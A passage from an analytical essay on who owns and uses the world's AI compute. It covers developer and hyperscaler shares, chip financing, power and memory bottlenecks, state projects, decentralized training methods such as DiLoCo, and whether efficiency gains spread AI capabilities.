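| 2029 | 63% | 71% | Over 100% | 35% |
| 2030 | 84% | 95% | – | 41% |

On You's figures, the two developers' share of the world's compute would pass 100% in 2031, which is impossible, so its growth has to slow before then. Each year the two developers would add three times the compute they started the year with, while the world as a whole would add twice its own. Their share of new compute would therefore be one and a half times their share of existing compute. Once they held two thirds of existing compute, they would need every new chip in the world to keep growing at that rate. They could also take over chips that other companies already use, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, but this would only postpone the limit.

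If the world's compute grows more slowly than You assumed, as Epoch AI's later sales figures suggest, the limit arrives sooner. But the two developers depend on the same factories as everyone else, so their growth would probably slow too. According to You, OpenAI's internal forecast is "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. To reach 12 gigawatts, its power would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold before. With better chips, its computing power would grow somewhat faster than that. The last column, in which the two companies use around 40% of the world's compute in 2030, therefore looks the most plausible.

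You also considers what would happen if they tried to keep growing fourfold after running out of room. Total spending on AI compute would have to more than double every year. If it was \$1 trillion in 2027, doubling would take it to \$8 trillion in 2030. You thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

### Patel's forecast for 2028

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to reach that point sooner. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he says they are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027, judging from contracts they have already signed. If the trend continues, he expects them to control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028.

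Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, and agrees that this would bring the total to more than 200. If the two developers started with 4 gigawatts and took 30%, 45% and 75% of the additions, they would have 88 gigawatts, or 44% of the total. Their share of computing power would be higher, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If each year's chips did 1.5 times as much per watt as the previous year's, the developers would have about 55% of computing power. With the same chips but only half of the 2028 additions, they would have about 42%. Patel's forecast therefore depends on the two developers outbidding nearly everyone else in 2028.

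He has doubts about that himself. Compute now rents for about \$10 million to \$15 million per megawatt a year, and he points out that anyone can cover that rent by downloading Kimi's weights and selling access to the model. To take 70% or more of new compute, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay perhaps \$25 million to \$50 million per megawatt a year, and he isn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell them that much compute. Safety rules could also weaken their bids, because a developer that can't release its best model earns less from each megawatt.

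### Who is buying the new chips

Current spending is a better guide to who will own compute in 2030 than today's stock of chips, which will matter very little by then. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold by the end of 2025 will make up 15% of it by the end of 2027 and less than 1% by the end of 2030. The hyperscalers owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025. If they bought 60% of new compute from then on, their share would fall to about 62% by the end of 2027.

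The plans for 2026 come from company guidance collected in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German article for investors. Oracle's figure is for the financial year ending in May 2027.

| Company | Planned investment (\$ billion) | Share of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 23% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 200 | 21% |
| Microsoft | 170 | 17% |
| Meta | 140 | 14% |
| Oracle | 92.5 | 10% |
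| SpaceX | 85.6 | 9% |
| CoreWeave | 38 | 4% |
| Nebius | 27 | 3% |

The five hyperscalers account for about 85% of this spending. The figures also include rockets, warehouses and ordinary servers, and leave out many smaller buyers, so they don't directly measure shares of compute. But they give no sign that the hyperscalers are losing their lead this year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that the largest four spent over \$210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by \$5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

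SpaceX is the company most likely to change how compute ownership is distributed. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, says SpaceX plans to spend \$278 billion on its Colossus data centers in 2027. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend as much as \$1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If both figures proved right, SpaceX would account for 19% of the combined spending, although it owned only about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. But its plan is more than three times what it expects to invest in 2026, and depends on raising a great deal more money.

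Even the hyperscalers are running short of cash. Google, Meta and Amazon together had \$36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but a shortfall of \$45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua. LaC News24 reports that the five hyperscalers sold \$218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. If lenders lost confidence, spending would fall everywhere, but smaller borrowers would probably have to stop first.

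Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave are especially exposed to this. Patel says a typical cloud company has to sign up a customer before it can borrow to build, so by the time it owns the chips, it has already promised them at an agreed price. Meta and SpaceX can build first and choose a customer later. Patel says SpaceX sold finished capacity at \$25 million to \$40 million per megawatt, far above the usual price. So a specialist cloud can own a lot of chips and still have much less bargaining power than SpaceX.

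### Developers as owners

OpenAI and Anthropic also want their own compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, and Patel says Anthropic is installing them with Fluidstack, a data center company. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD has agreed to invest up to \$5 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI is developing its own chips.

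These purchases may not show up clearly in the ownership estimates, which have counted TPUs as Google's. Epoch AI estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or a tenth of all the compute sold by the end of 2025. If Anthropic bought a large part of such shipments, the old method would overstate Google's share.

A developer that owns its chips doesn't have to worry about a cloud provider ending its lease. Ownership by developers would weaken the hyperscalers, but it wouldn't necessarily spread power more widely. If the two largest users of compute became two of its largest owners, they would gain control over compute that they now share with their suppliers.

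### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Chip suppliers increasingly help their customers borrow, and OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, is the largest example. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee \$250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia was considering a \$250 billion guarantee for the site, plus \$350 billion of financing for chips. Nvidia signed a much smaller deal in August, which capped the guarantee at \$105 billion and covered only the first 4.25 gigawatts.

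Press accounts disagree about what Nvidia guaranteed. *Nvidia to provide up to \$105 billion guarantee* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, says the guarantee covers part of the lease and power payments as well as a minimum value for the site. But Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's \$105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, says Nvidia is backing the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent. *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, agrees with Dina.

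Nvidia's regulatory filing mostly supports the second reading. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest \$1.5B, provide up to \$105B guarantee*, explains that the filing describes "residual-value guarantees". They take effect if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or otherwise fails to make required payments. The owner, SoftBank's SB Energy, would then try to find another tenant or a buyer. If the guaranteed minimum value is $G$ and the owner recovers $R$, Nvidia pays

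$$\max(0,\; G-R)$$

up to the overall cap. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed \$20 billion and the owner recovered \$14 billion, Nvidia would pay \$6 billion. OpenAI would owe Nvidia that money, but an insolvent company might never repay it. OpenAI is also most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and in that case new tenants would pay less and Nvidia's own sales would be falling.

The guarantee gives Nvidia some influence over who uses the site. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease, make SB Energy look for another tenant or start a sale. Nvidia will also be the only chip supplier for at least the first half of the campus. OpenAI would lease the buildings for 20 years. The Wall Street Journal reports that Nvidia has discussed financing OpenAI's purchase of the chips. OpenAI could therefore own the chips while SB Energy owns the data center.

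Cyprus Mail reports that Nvidia and six financial institutions hope to raise more than \$500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Such arrangements may spread ownership by helping companies that couldn't otherwise afford data centers. But they also make more owners dependent on Nvidia, which can favour customers who use its chips.

### Electricity

Data center owners can't get a grid connection quickly just by paying more. At \$60 a megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about \$530 million a year. A gigawatt of compute rents for \$10 billion to \$15 billion a year, so its owner could pay several times the normal price for power and still make money. But the owner loses around \$1 billion in rent for each month of delay. The companies and officials who decide when a site gets power therefore have much more leverage than you would expect from the electricity bill.

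Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. Equipment is also scarce. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the main makers of large gas turbines, had sold nearly all of its production through 2028. Patel describes people buying turbines just to resell them. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that the American supply of large power transformers would fall 30% short of demand that year.

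Many developers therefore generate their own power. SpaceX used gas turbines at Colossus, and SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of generation for the Ohio campus, but they expect only the first 800 megawatts of the campus to come online in 2028. On-site plants avoid some of the wait for the grid but need the same scarce turbines. Developers can also train a model across several sites, so no single site has to supply all the power.

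Patel's forecast would require a large increase in electricity supply. He forecasts 50 gigawatts of new AI capacity in 2027 and says that about 70% of new capacity is in the United States, which would mean 35 gigawatts there. Average American electricity use is roughly 480 gigawatts, so running those chips continuously would add about 7% in one year. American demand barely grew for most of the past two decades. Chip supply may still limit AI growth more than electricity does, as Patel argued in February 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers* (2026). But his forecast leaves little room for delays in building power plants.

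A shortage of electricity mostly favours companies that already have it. An owner with a gigawatt connection can replace old chips with new ones and get several times as much computing power from the same supply, while a newcomer has to wait to get any power. Large companies can also reserve turbines years ahead and pay for power plants themselves.

Utilities and state governments gain some control. A regulated utility usually can't sell a connection to the highest bidder, so it decides which customers to connect and on what conditions. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. In 2026, Texas also paused data center approvals. Patel mentions the Texas moratoriums, New York's ban on data centers, and an Ohio proposal to make developers pay the property taxes of everyone nearby. He expects measures like these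 to reduce supply and raise costs.

The Texas pause on new approvals matters because the state has been one of the easiest places to build. But the pause doesn't give the state control over whom existing owners serve, and it makes their sites more valuable by keeping competitors out. Developers can also take their next projects to other states. Texas would gain lasting influence only if it attached conditions to later approvals and enough other states did the same. So far, states seem better able to slow the growth of compute than to share control of it.

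China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 in the United States, although much of China's was solar and wind power that doesn't run all the time. Patel expects China to have no more than 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2028, but thinks it could add 50 in 2029, equivalent to perhaps 20 gigawatts of American chips. Its plentiful power could then become an advantage as American builders struggle to find more. The Gulf states have gas, land and money, but they still depend on Washington for licences to get the best chips.

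### Memory chips

A few memory suppliers can limit growth more directly. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, cites an estimate that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. Seventy gigawatts would need almost 12 million wafers a year, roughly half of what the world's DRAM factories can now produce. These factories also supply makers of phones and ordinary computers, so AI companies would have to outbid them while manufacturers built new plants.

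Dylan Patel says memory companies have raised prices quickly and now capture more of AI's value than TSMC. Scarce memory helps large chip buyers, which can sign long contracts and pay in advance. It also gives SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron a share of the profits, and South Korea some political leverage. The suppliers' influence over who gets compute should weaken once new factories open, unless demand still exceeds supply.

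### State-backed compute

Governments have announced far more compute than they operate. The European Union's largest public AI machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. Britain's Isambard-AI, which also opened in 2025, has about 5,400. India's government had arranged access to about 38,000 chips by late 2025. Private companies own most of them, and the government subsidises their use by Indian researchers and startups.

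The announced projects are much larger. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If it built all five by the end of 2028 with chips five times as powerful as the H100, they would provide 2.5 million H100e. That would be less than 1% of the world's compute if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year. In October 2025 South Korea announced plans for more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, with about 50,000 for government projects and most of the rest for large companies such as Samsung.

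The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for a country its size, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi announced in May 2025. The developer, G42, aimed to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Five gigawatts would be about 2.5% of the total Patel expects by the end of 2028, a large share for a country of about 11 million people. But OpenAI and Oracle were to operate the first gigawatt, and the chips need American export licences, so the Emirates would own part of the infrastructure without fully controlling it.

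State projects haven't yet reversed the decline in Europe's share of AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, assumes that the region has about 5% of the world total, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. Both figures are assumptions, but a decline is plausible given how much faster American companies are spending. At this scale, public compute can protect research and essential services, but it can't give most governments much influence over the world market.

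### Three paths to 2030

On current evidence, the most likely outcome is that OpenAI and Anthropic roughly double their share of compute use while the hyperscalers' share of ownership stays near 70% or falls slightly. This is a reason to expect more power to concentrate among the largest users of compute. It is a weaker reason to expect the hyperscalers to become more powerful, particularly if SpaceX and the developers buy many more chips.

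Control would become more concentrated if OpenAI and Anthropic used more than half of the world's compute and a handful of companies owned nearly all of it. An early sign would be if the two developers took more than half of the compute added in 2027 and rents on new long-term contracts rose above \$25 million per megawatt. Patel expects most compute to rent for less than \$20 million per megawatt even at the end of that year, so rents that high would mean buyers were competing harder than he predicts.

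In a stable world, the largest companies would keep growing but gain little on everyone else. The two developers' share of the world's computing power in use might level off at about a third, while the hyperscalers would still own about 70% of the total. If this is happening, the developers' yearly growth in computing power should fall to the world's rate by 2027 or 2028.

Control would loosen if the hyperscalers bought less than 60% of new compute for several quarters and many different buyers bought the rest. It would loosen little if SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic bought all of the share the hyperscalers gave up. A growing share for owners outside the ten largest would be better evidence, provided their new data centers were running.

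## Whether distributed computing would loosen owners' hold

If people could pool chips scattered around the world and use them like one large data center, the biggest owners of compute might lose some of their power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A hyperscaler can spread one training run across several of its own sites, or many independent owners can train a model together over the internet. Only the second way spreads the ownership of compute as well as its location.

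### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different parts of a batch of text. Each group calculates how the model's weights should change, and the groups combine their results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update each other several times a second. Each full update is about as large as the model, and one broken chip can hold up all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

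Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralized training, estimates in *Decentralized Training Looms* that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data center. A developer who simply connected chips over the internet would leave them idle nearly all the time.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of chips, or worker, starts with a copy of the same model and trains it on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. It then compares its weights with the ones it started from. An "outer optimizer" averages these differences across all $M$ workers and uses the average to update the shared model:

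$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta_{\text{old}}, \Delta)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the shared weights at the start of the round, and $\theta_m$ is worker $m$'s weights at the end. The simplest outer optimizer would set the shared weights to the average of the workers' weights. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that the model turns out much better if the optimizer also has momentum, meaning it carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. Later versions compress the differences before sending them, by rounding the numbers or leaving out the smallest.

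INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, shows how much this saves. Its workers took about 38 minutes to complete 100 steps, or 23 seconds each. If a worker sends and receives one update of $N$ parameters at $b$ bits each, over a link that carries $B$ bits a second, the exchange takes

$$T = \frac{2Nb}{B}$$

The table assumes a link of 1 gigabit a second and no training during the exchange.

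| Method | Time per exchange | Training between exchanges | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, 32 bits | 10.7 minutes | 23 seconds | 3% |
| Exchange after 100 steps, 32 bits | 10.7 minutes | 38 minutes | 78% |
| Exchange after 100 steps, 8 bits | 2.7 minutes | 38 minutes | 93% |

INTELLECT-1 used the last of these methods, but its exchanges took 8.3 minutes on average, so its real connections were slower. On a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take 44 minutes, and the chips would spend more than half their time waiting.

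Training separately can also lower the quality of the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which going from one worker to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to reach the same quality. Douillard and colleagues found no such loss with eight workers on models of up to 9 billion parameters, so the loss may be smaller with newer methods. Nobody has shown this for thousands of workers.

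### One owner with many sites

Large owners can train across several sites without DiLoCo because they can afford dedicated cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with spare capacity. The 4,800 kilometers of fiber between them would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about \$410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

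Methods like DiLoCo let owners train a model across distant data centers with cheaper links. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centers can roughly provide. The newest version of the method, Decoupled DiLoCo, doesn't wait for slow or broken groups of chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue without failed chips.

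Miller (2026) points out in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* that Google could also use distributed training to put idle chips to work across its data centers. In one Google experiment, quadrupling the number of workers whenever spare chips were available cut training time by 38%, with no loss of quality.

These techniques mostly help existing owners get around limits on grid power. A utility that refuses a 5-gigawatt connection has less influence over a company that can spread its chips across ten smaller sites, but the company still owns those chips. Epoch expects companies to prefer large single campuses, which are simpler to run, as long as they can get the power.

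### Training on other people's chips

Training runs that pool hardware from independent participants are much smaller. The table lists the most important ones. Where the developers don't give the number of operations, it is estimated at six per parameter per token.

| Run | Model and training data | Operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s |
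| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | Further training of a 32-billion-parameter model | Not comparable | More than 800 nodes |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | About 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | About 5 × 10²³ | At least 70 over the run, at most 20 at once |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²² | 330 outside nodes over the run, about 60 at once |

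Covenant-72B is the best evidence that distributed training can produce a decent model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Two other models trained this way, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, scored 32.7% and 24.2%. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B therefore roughly matched a model released almost three years earlier, in 2023.

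Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. Participants could also rent them from a cloud company, but the cloud company would still own the chips. Participants' internet connections may also have been faster than the reported figures suggest. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second and an average exchange time of 70 seconds. Based on their compression settings, each participant's update would be about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of those at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. An exchange time of 70 seconds fits a connection of about 4 gigabits a second much better.

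Pluralis-8B used smaller chips, mostly consumer models such as the RTX 4090 and 5090, which joined and left throughout the 40-day run. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages so that no participant had to hold all of it. They kept copies of the same stage in agreement by averaging a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps. The model learned almost as well as one trained with the same methods on a conventional cluster.

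Although 330 outside nodes took part, the run still depended on its organiser, Pluralis, for much of its compute. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which supplied 30% of the pooled compute. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If these were as powerful as the others, Pluralis supplied more than half of the compute. The outside nodes had a median memory of 504 gigabytes, far more than a gaming PC has, so many of them probably ran on servers rather than home computers.

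### How long catching up would take

Epoch estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs recently about fivefold. If the gap is a factor of $G$ and the two kinds of run grow by factors of $g_d$ and $g_f$ a year, closing it takes

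$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln(g_d/g_f)}$$

years. A gap of exactly 1,000 gives five years, and Epoch's own estimate is five and a half. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. If decentralized runs grew tenfold a year, catching up would take ten years, and at fivefold it would never happen.

Covenant-72B doesn't show continued 20-fold growth. Its compute falls within the range Epoch had given for the largest decentralized runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations. To stay on the trend, somebody would have to complete a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, which is about 25 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

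Epoch thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be the main obstacle to decentralized training, but doubts that decentralized developers will gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the runs behind GPT-4 and Llama 3. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about \$30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt of AI compute and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That would have been enough for a frontier model in 2025, but frontier training runs will be much larger by the time anyone builds such a network.

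A smaller network could still be useful. If companies stopped releasing good open-weight models, it could keep training new ones, though they would be well behind the frontier. It could also improve existing models, as INTELLECT-2 did. In this kind of reinforcement learning, many computers generate attempts at problems and a central group of chips trains the model on them. The computers can work with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to wait for each update. Generating attempts is much easier to distribute than training, and it used four times as much compute in INTELLECT-2.

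### Running models on distributed hardware

Inference needs even less communication between owners. A computer that can hold a whole model only has to receive the question and send back the answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that rapid growth in inference at deployment would reduce the need for power-intensive data centers. But a hyperscaler can also spread inference over many small sites, so moving away from large data centers doesn't necessarily spread ownership.

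Liberman and Liberman (2026), in *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI*, argue that an open network for inference would limit what any hyperscaler could demand from customers, even without outperforming the hyperscalers, because it would make them "optional". The brothers founded such a network, Gonka, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. The argument is still reasonable, as long as the network has enough capacity for customers to switch to it.

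The most capable open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 49 consumer cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. If those cards were in 49 homes and each connection took 28 milliseconds (the median delay among Pluralis-8B's outside nodes), generating one token would take about 1.4 seconds. The network could work on many requests at once, so this might be acceptable for jobs that can run overnight, but it would be far too slow for an agent that has to write thousands of tokens before its next action.

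### How much hardware could join

Reliable counts of powerful consumer GPUs are hard to find, but 10 million owners of cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory is probably a generous estimate. A card like the RTX 4090 or 5090 can do about a fifth as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so 10 million of them would equal about 2 million H100e, or a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If one owner in ten contributed a card half the time, the network would average 100,000 H100e, which is 0.5% of the world total and a seventh of Amazon's New Carlisle data center. Each card could run a compressed model of around 30 billion parameters by itself.

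Data centers probably have far more idle compute than homes do. If a fifth of the world's AI chips were idle at the end of 2025 (a guess, since owners don't publish this), their capacity was about 4 million H100e. But hyperscalers owned 71% of all AI compute. If their chips were idle as often as everyone else's, other owners had only about 1.2 million H100e to spare. Pooling the spare chips of smaller clouds, companies and universities therefore looks more promising than recruiting gamers. Pooling would be harder in a shortage, when owners can easily find paying customers.

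### Obstacles and possible answers

Memory limits training less than it used to. Pluralis's method splits the model into stages so that cards with little memory can take part, and it compresses the data passed between stages about 100-fold. The method works better for larger models because, as models grow, the calculation increases faster than the data the stages have to exchange.

Unreliable participants seem manageable too, as Pluralis-8B kept a steady pace through 607 departures. Dishonest participants are harder to manage because they may copy someone else's work or try to damage the model. In Covenant-72B, a validator tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model, and penalised participants whose updates helped more with random text than with their assigned text. The system also scaled updates so that none could dominate. Pluralis relied more on a central gatekeeper, which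 checked each participant's software and could exclude a node by refusing to renew its credentials. This may have made the run safer, but it also gave the organiser some of the power over access that decentralisation is supposed to remove.

Pluralis-8B processed 63% as much text per unit of theoretical computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. Consumer cards also use more electricity. Six RTX 4090s have about the same computing power as one H100 but draw up to 2.7 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as the H100. But at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, their electricity would cost about 40 cents an hour, or 64 cents after allowing for the lower efficiency, while an H100 rents for around \$2. People who already own the cards could therefore undercut a cloud company, though someone who had to buy them first would find it much harder.

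Funding is probably the most serious obstacle, because frontier runs cost billions of dollars and volunteers are unlikely to provide that much. Covenant-72B rewarded participants through a blockchain. Pluralis hopes that contributors can earn money from the models they help train. No participant would ever hold a model's complete weights, so customers would have to pay the network for access. Liberman and Liberman point to Bitcoin as proof that open networks can attract thousands of independent operators. But Bitcoin mining has moved from home computers to warehouses of specialised machines. A network that pays for computation attracts whoever can provide it most cheaply, and that may well be a large company.

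### When distribution would spread power

We should lower our estimate of how concentrated power over AI is if independently owned distributed networks provide several percent of the world's inference, at prices that make big cloud providers' customers willing to switch. A decentralized training run within a factor of ten of the frontier would be even stronger evidence. In both cases, participants would have to own their chips rather than rent them from the usual companies, and no organiser should be able to shut out a lawful user. So far, nothing comes close to meeting these conditions.

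The estimate should rise slightly if the main users of these methods are hyperscalers that link their own data centers. These companies could use more of their chips and build wherever power was available, while utilities and local governments would lose some of their ability to slow them down. Decentralized training could also weaken rules that depend on monitoring large data centers, even if it remained far too small to compete with the companies that own them.

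## Whether efficiency gains spread AI power or deepen its concentration

People with few chips can pool them, or they can wait until the same work needs less compute. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over \$1,000 in 2017 and \$5 by 2021. But the largest owners of compute benefit from the same improvements, so it isn't obvious that efficiency spreads power.

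### Access and performance

The photograph figures come from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which sets out the standard model of the problem. A developer spends $i$ dollars, which buys $f_h(i)$ operations at current hardware prices. Its algorithms turn those operations into a model with performance $p$:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Over time, chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, buys better performance each year. The biggest spender therefore reaches new capabilities first. Mid-sized companies reach them later, and individuals later still, when the biggest spender already has something better.

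The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions overstate small developers' prospects, because the leading developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. The third understates what small developers can do, since anyone can download an open-weight model.

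The access effect matters most when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them and everyone else can catch up. The performance effect matters most in direct competition. A trading firm with a slightly faster model than its rivals may take most of the profit, however good the rivals' models are. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical lead, for example by building its model into software those customers already use.

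### A hundredfold difference in compute

Suppose one developer has 100 times as much compute as another, and the larger one has just trained the first model that can do some important task. Algorithms improve threefold a year for both. If the larger developer has $C_L$, the smaller has $C_S$ and efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ a year, the smaller one reaches the same level after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_L/C_S)}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

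The table gives each developer's effective compute, meaning the amount of today's compute that would produce an equally good model. The task needs 100 units. In the last column, the larger developer also increases its compute 3.6-fold a year.

| Years from now | Smaller developer | Larger developer, same compute | Larger developer, growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 9 | 900 | 12,000 |
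| 4 | 81 | 8,100 | 1.4 million |
| 5 | 243 | 24,300 | 15 million |

The smaller developer passes the threshold after 4.2 years whether the larger developer's compute stays constant or grows. The larger developer is still 100 times ahead if its compute stays constant, and about 60,000 times ahead after five years if its compute grows.

The same arithmetic applies to running models. If the smaller organisation can run 1,000 agents today and the larger one 100,000, a threefold yearly efficiency gain lets them run 100,000 and 10 million after 4.2 years. The smaller organisation can do far more than before, but it still has 1% of the combined workforce, and this share is what matters in the AI-workforce argument.

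So efficiency gains spread power if that power comes from passing a fixed threshold, but leave relative power unchanged if it comes from having more AI than rivals. The first case corresponds to uses that need one copy of a model, and the second to uses that need millions.

### When a better model stops mattering

A model trained with 100 times as much effective compute is better, but the difference might become too small to matter.

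Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will narrow the gap with the leaders. They compare a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends \$1,000, and measure each model's training loss (how badly it predicts text). Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows. Under their main assumptions, the leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though its spending keeps growing. They are less sure about models trained by reinforcement learning, and about competitive settings in which a tiny advantage decides who wins.

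Three of the same researchers later showed how much the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right. On most measures without a limit, the gap lasts if performance grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is an easy condition to meet because that function grows extremely slowly.

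By their estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so the larger developer in the example, with 100 times the compute, would have about half the smaller one's error rate. Suppose the smaller developer's model makes a mistake in one step out of 100 and the larger one's in one out of 200. If any mistake ruins a task, the models can complete tasks of about 70 and 140 steps half the time. After efficiency triples every year for four years, both error rates have halved. The difference between them has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points, but the models can now complete tasks of about 140 and 280 steps, so the difference in task length has doubled.

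A customer who wants short jobs done reliably will soon stop caring which model they use. Chess engines, for example, are still improving, but one running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so the improvements no longer matter to anyone who just wants to beat a human. However, a customer who wants AI to run the longest possible project will keep paying for the leading developer's model.

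Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when one group uses a growing compute budget to do more tasks rather than to do each task better. This case matters more for the AI-workforce argument, and their mathematics gives no reason to think that the gap would close.

### How fast efficiency is improving

Researchers agree that efficiency is improving fast, but their estimates of the rate differ widely. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used newer models and found a faster rate. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* collects these and other estimates, along with its author's own guess.

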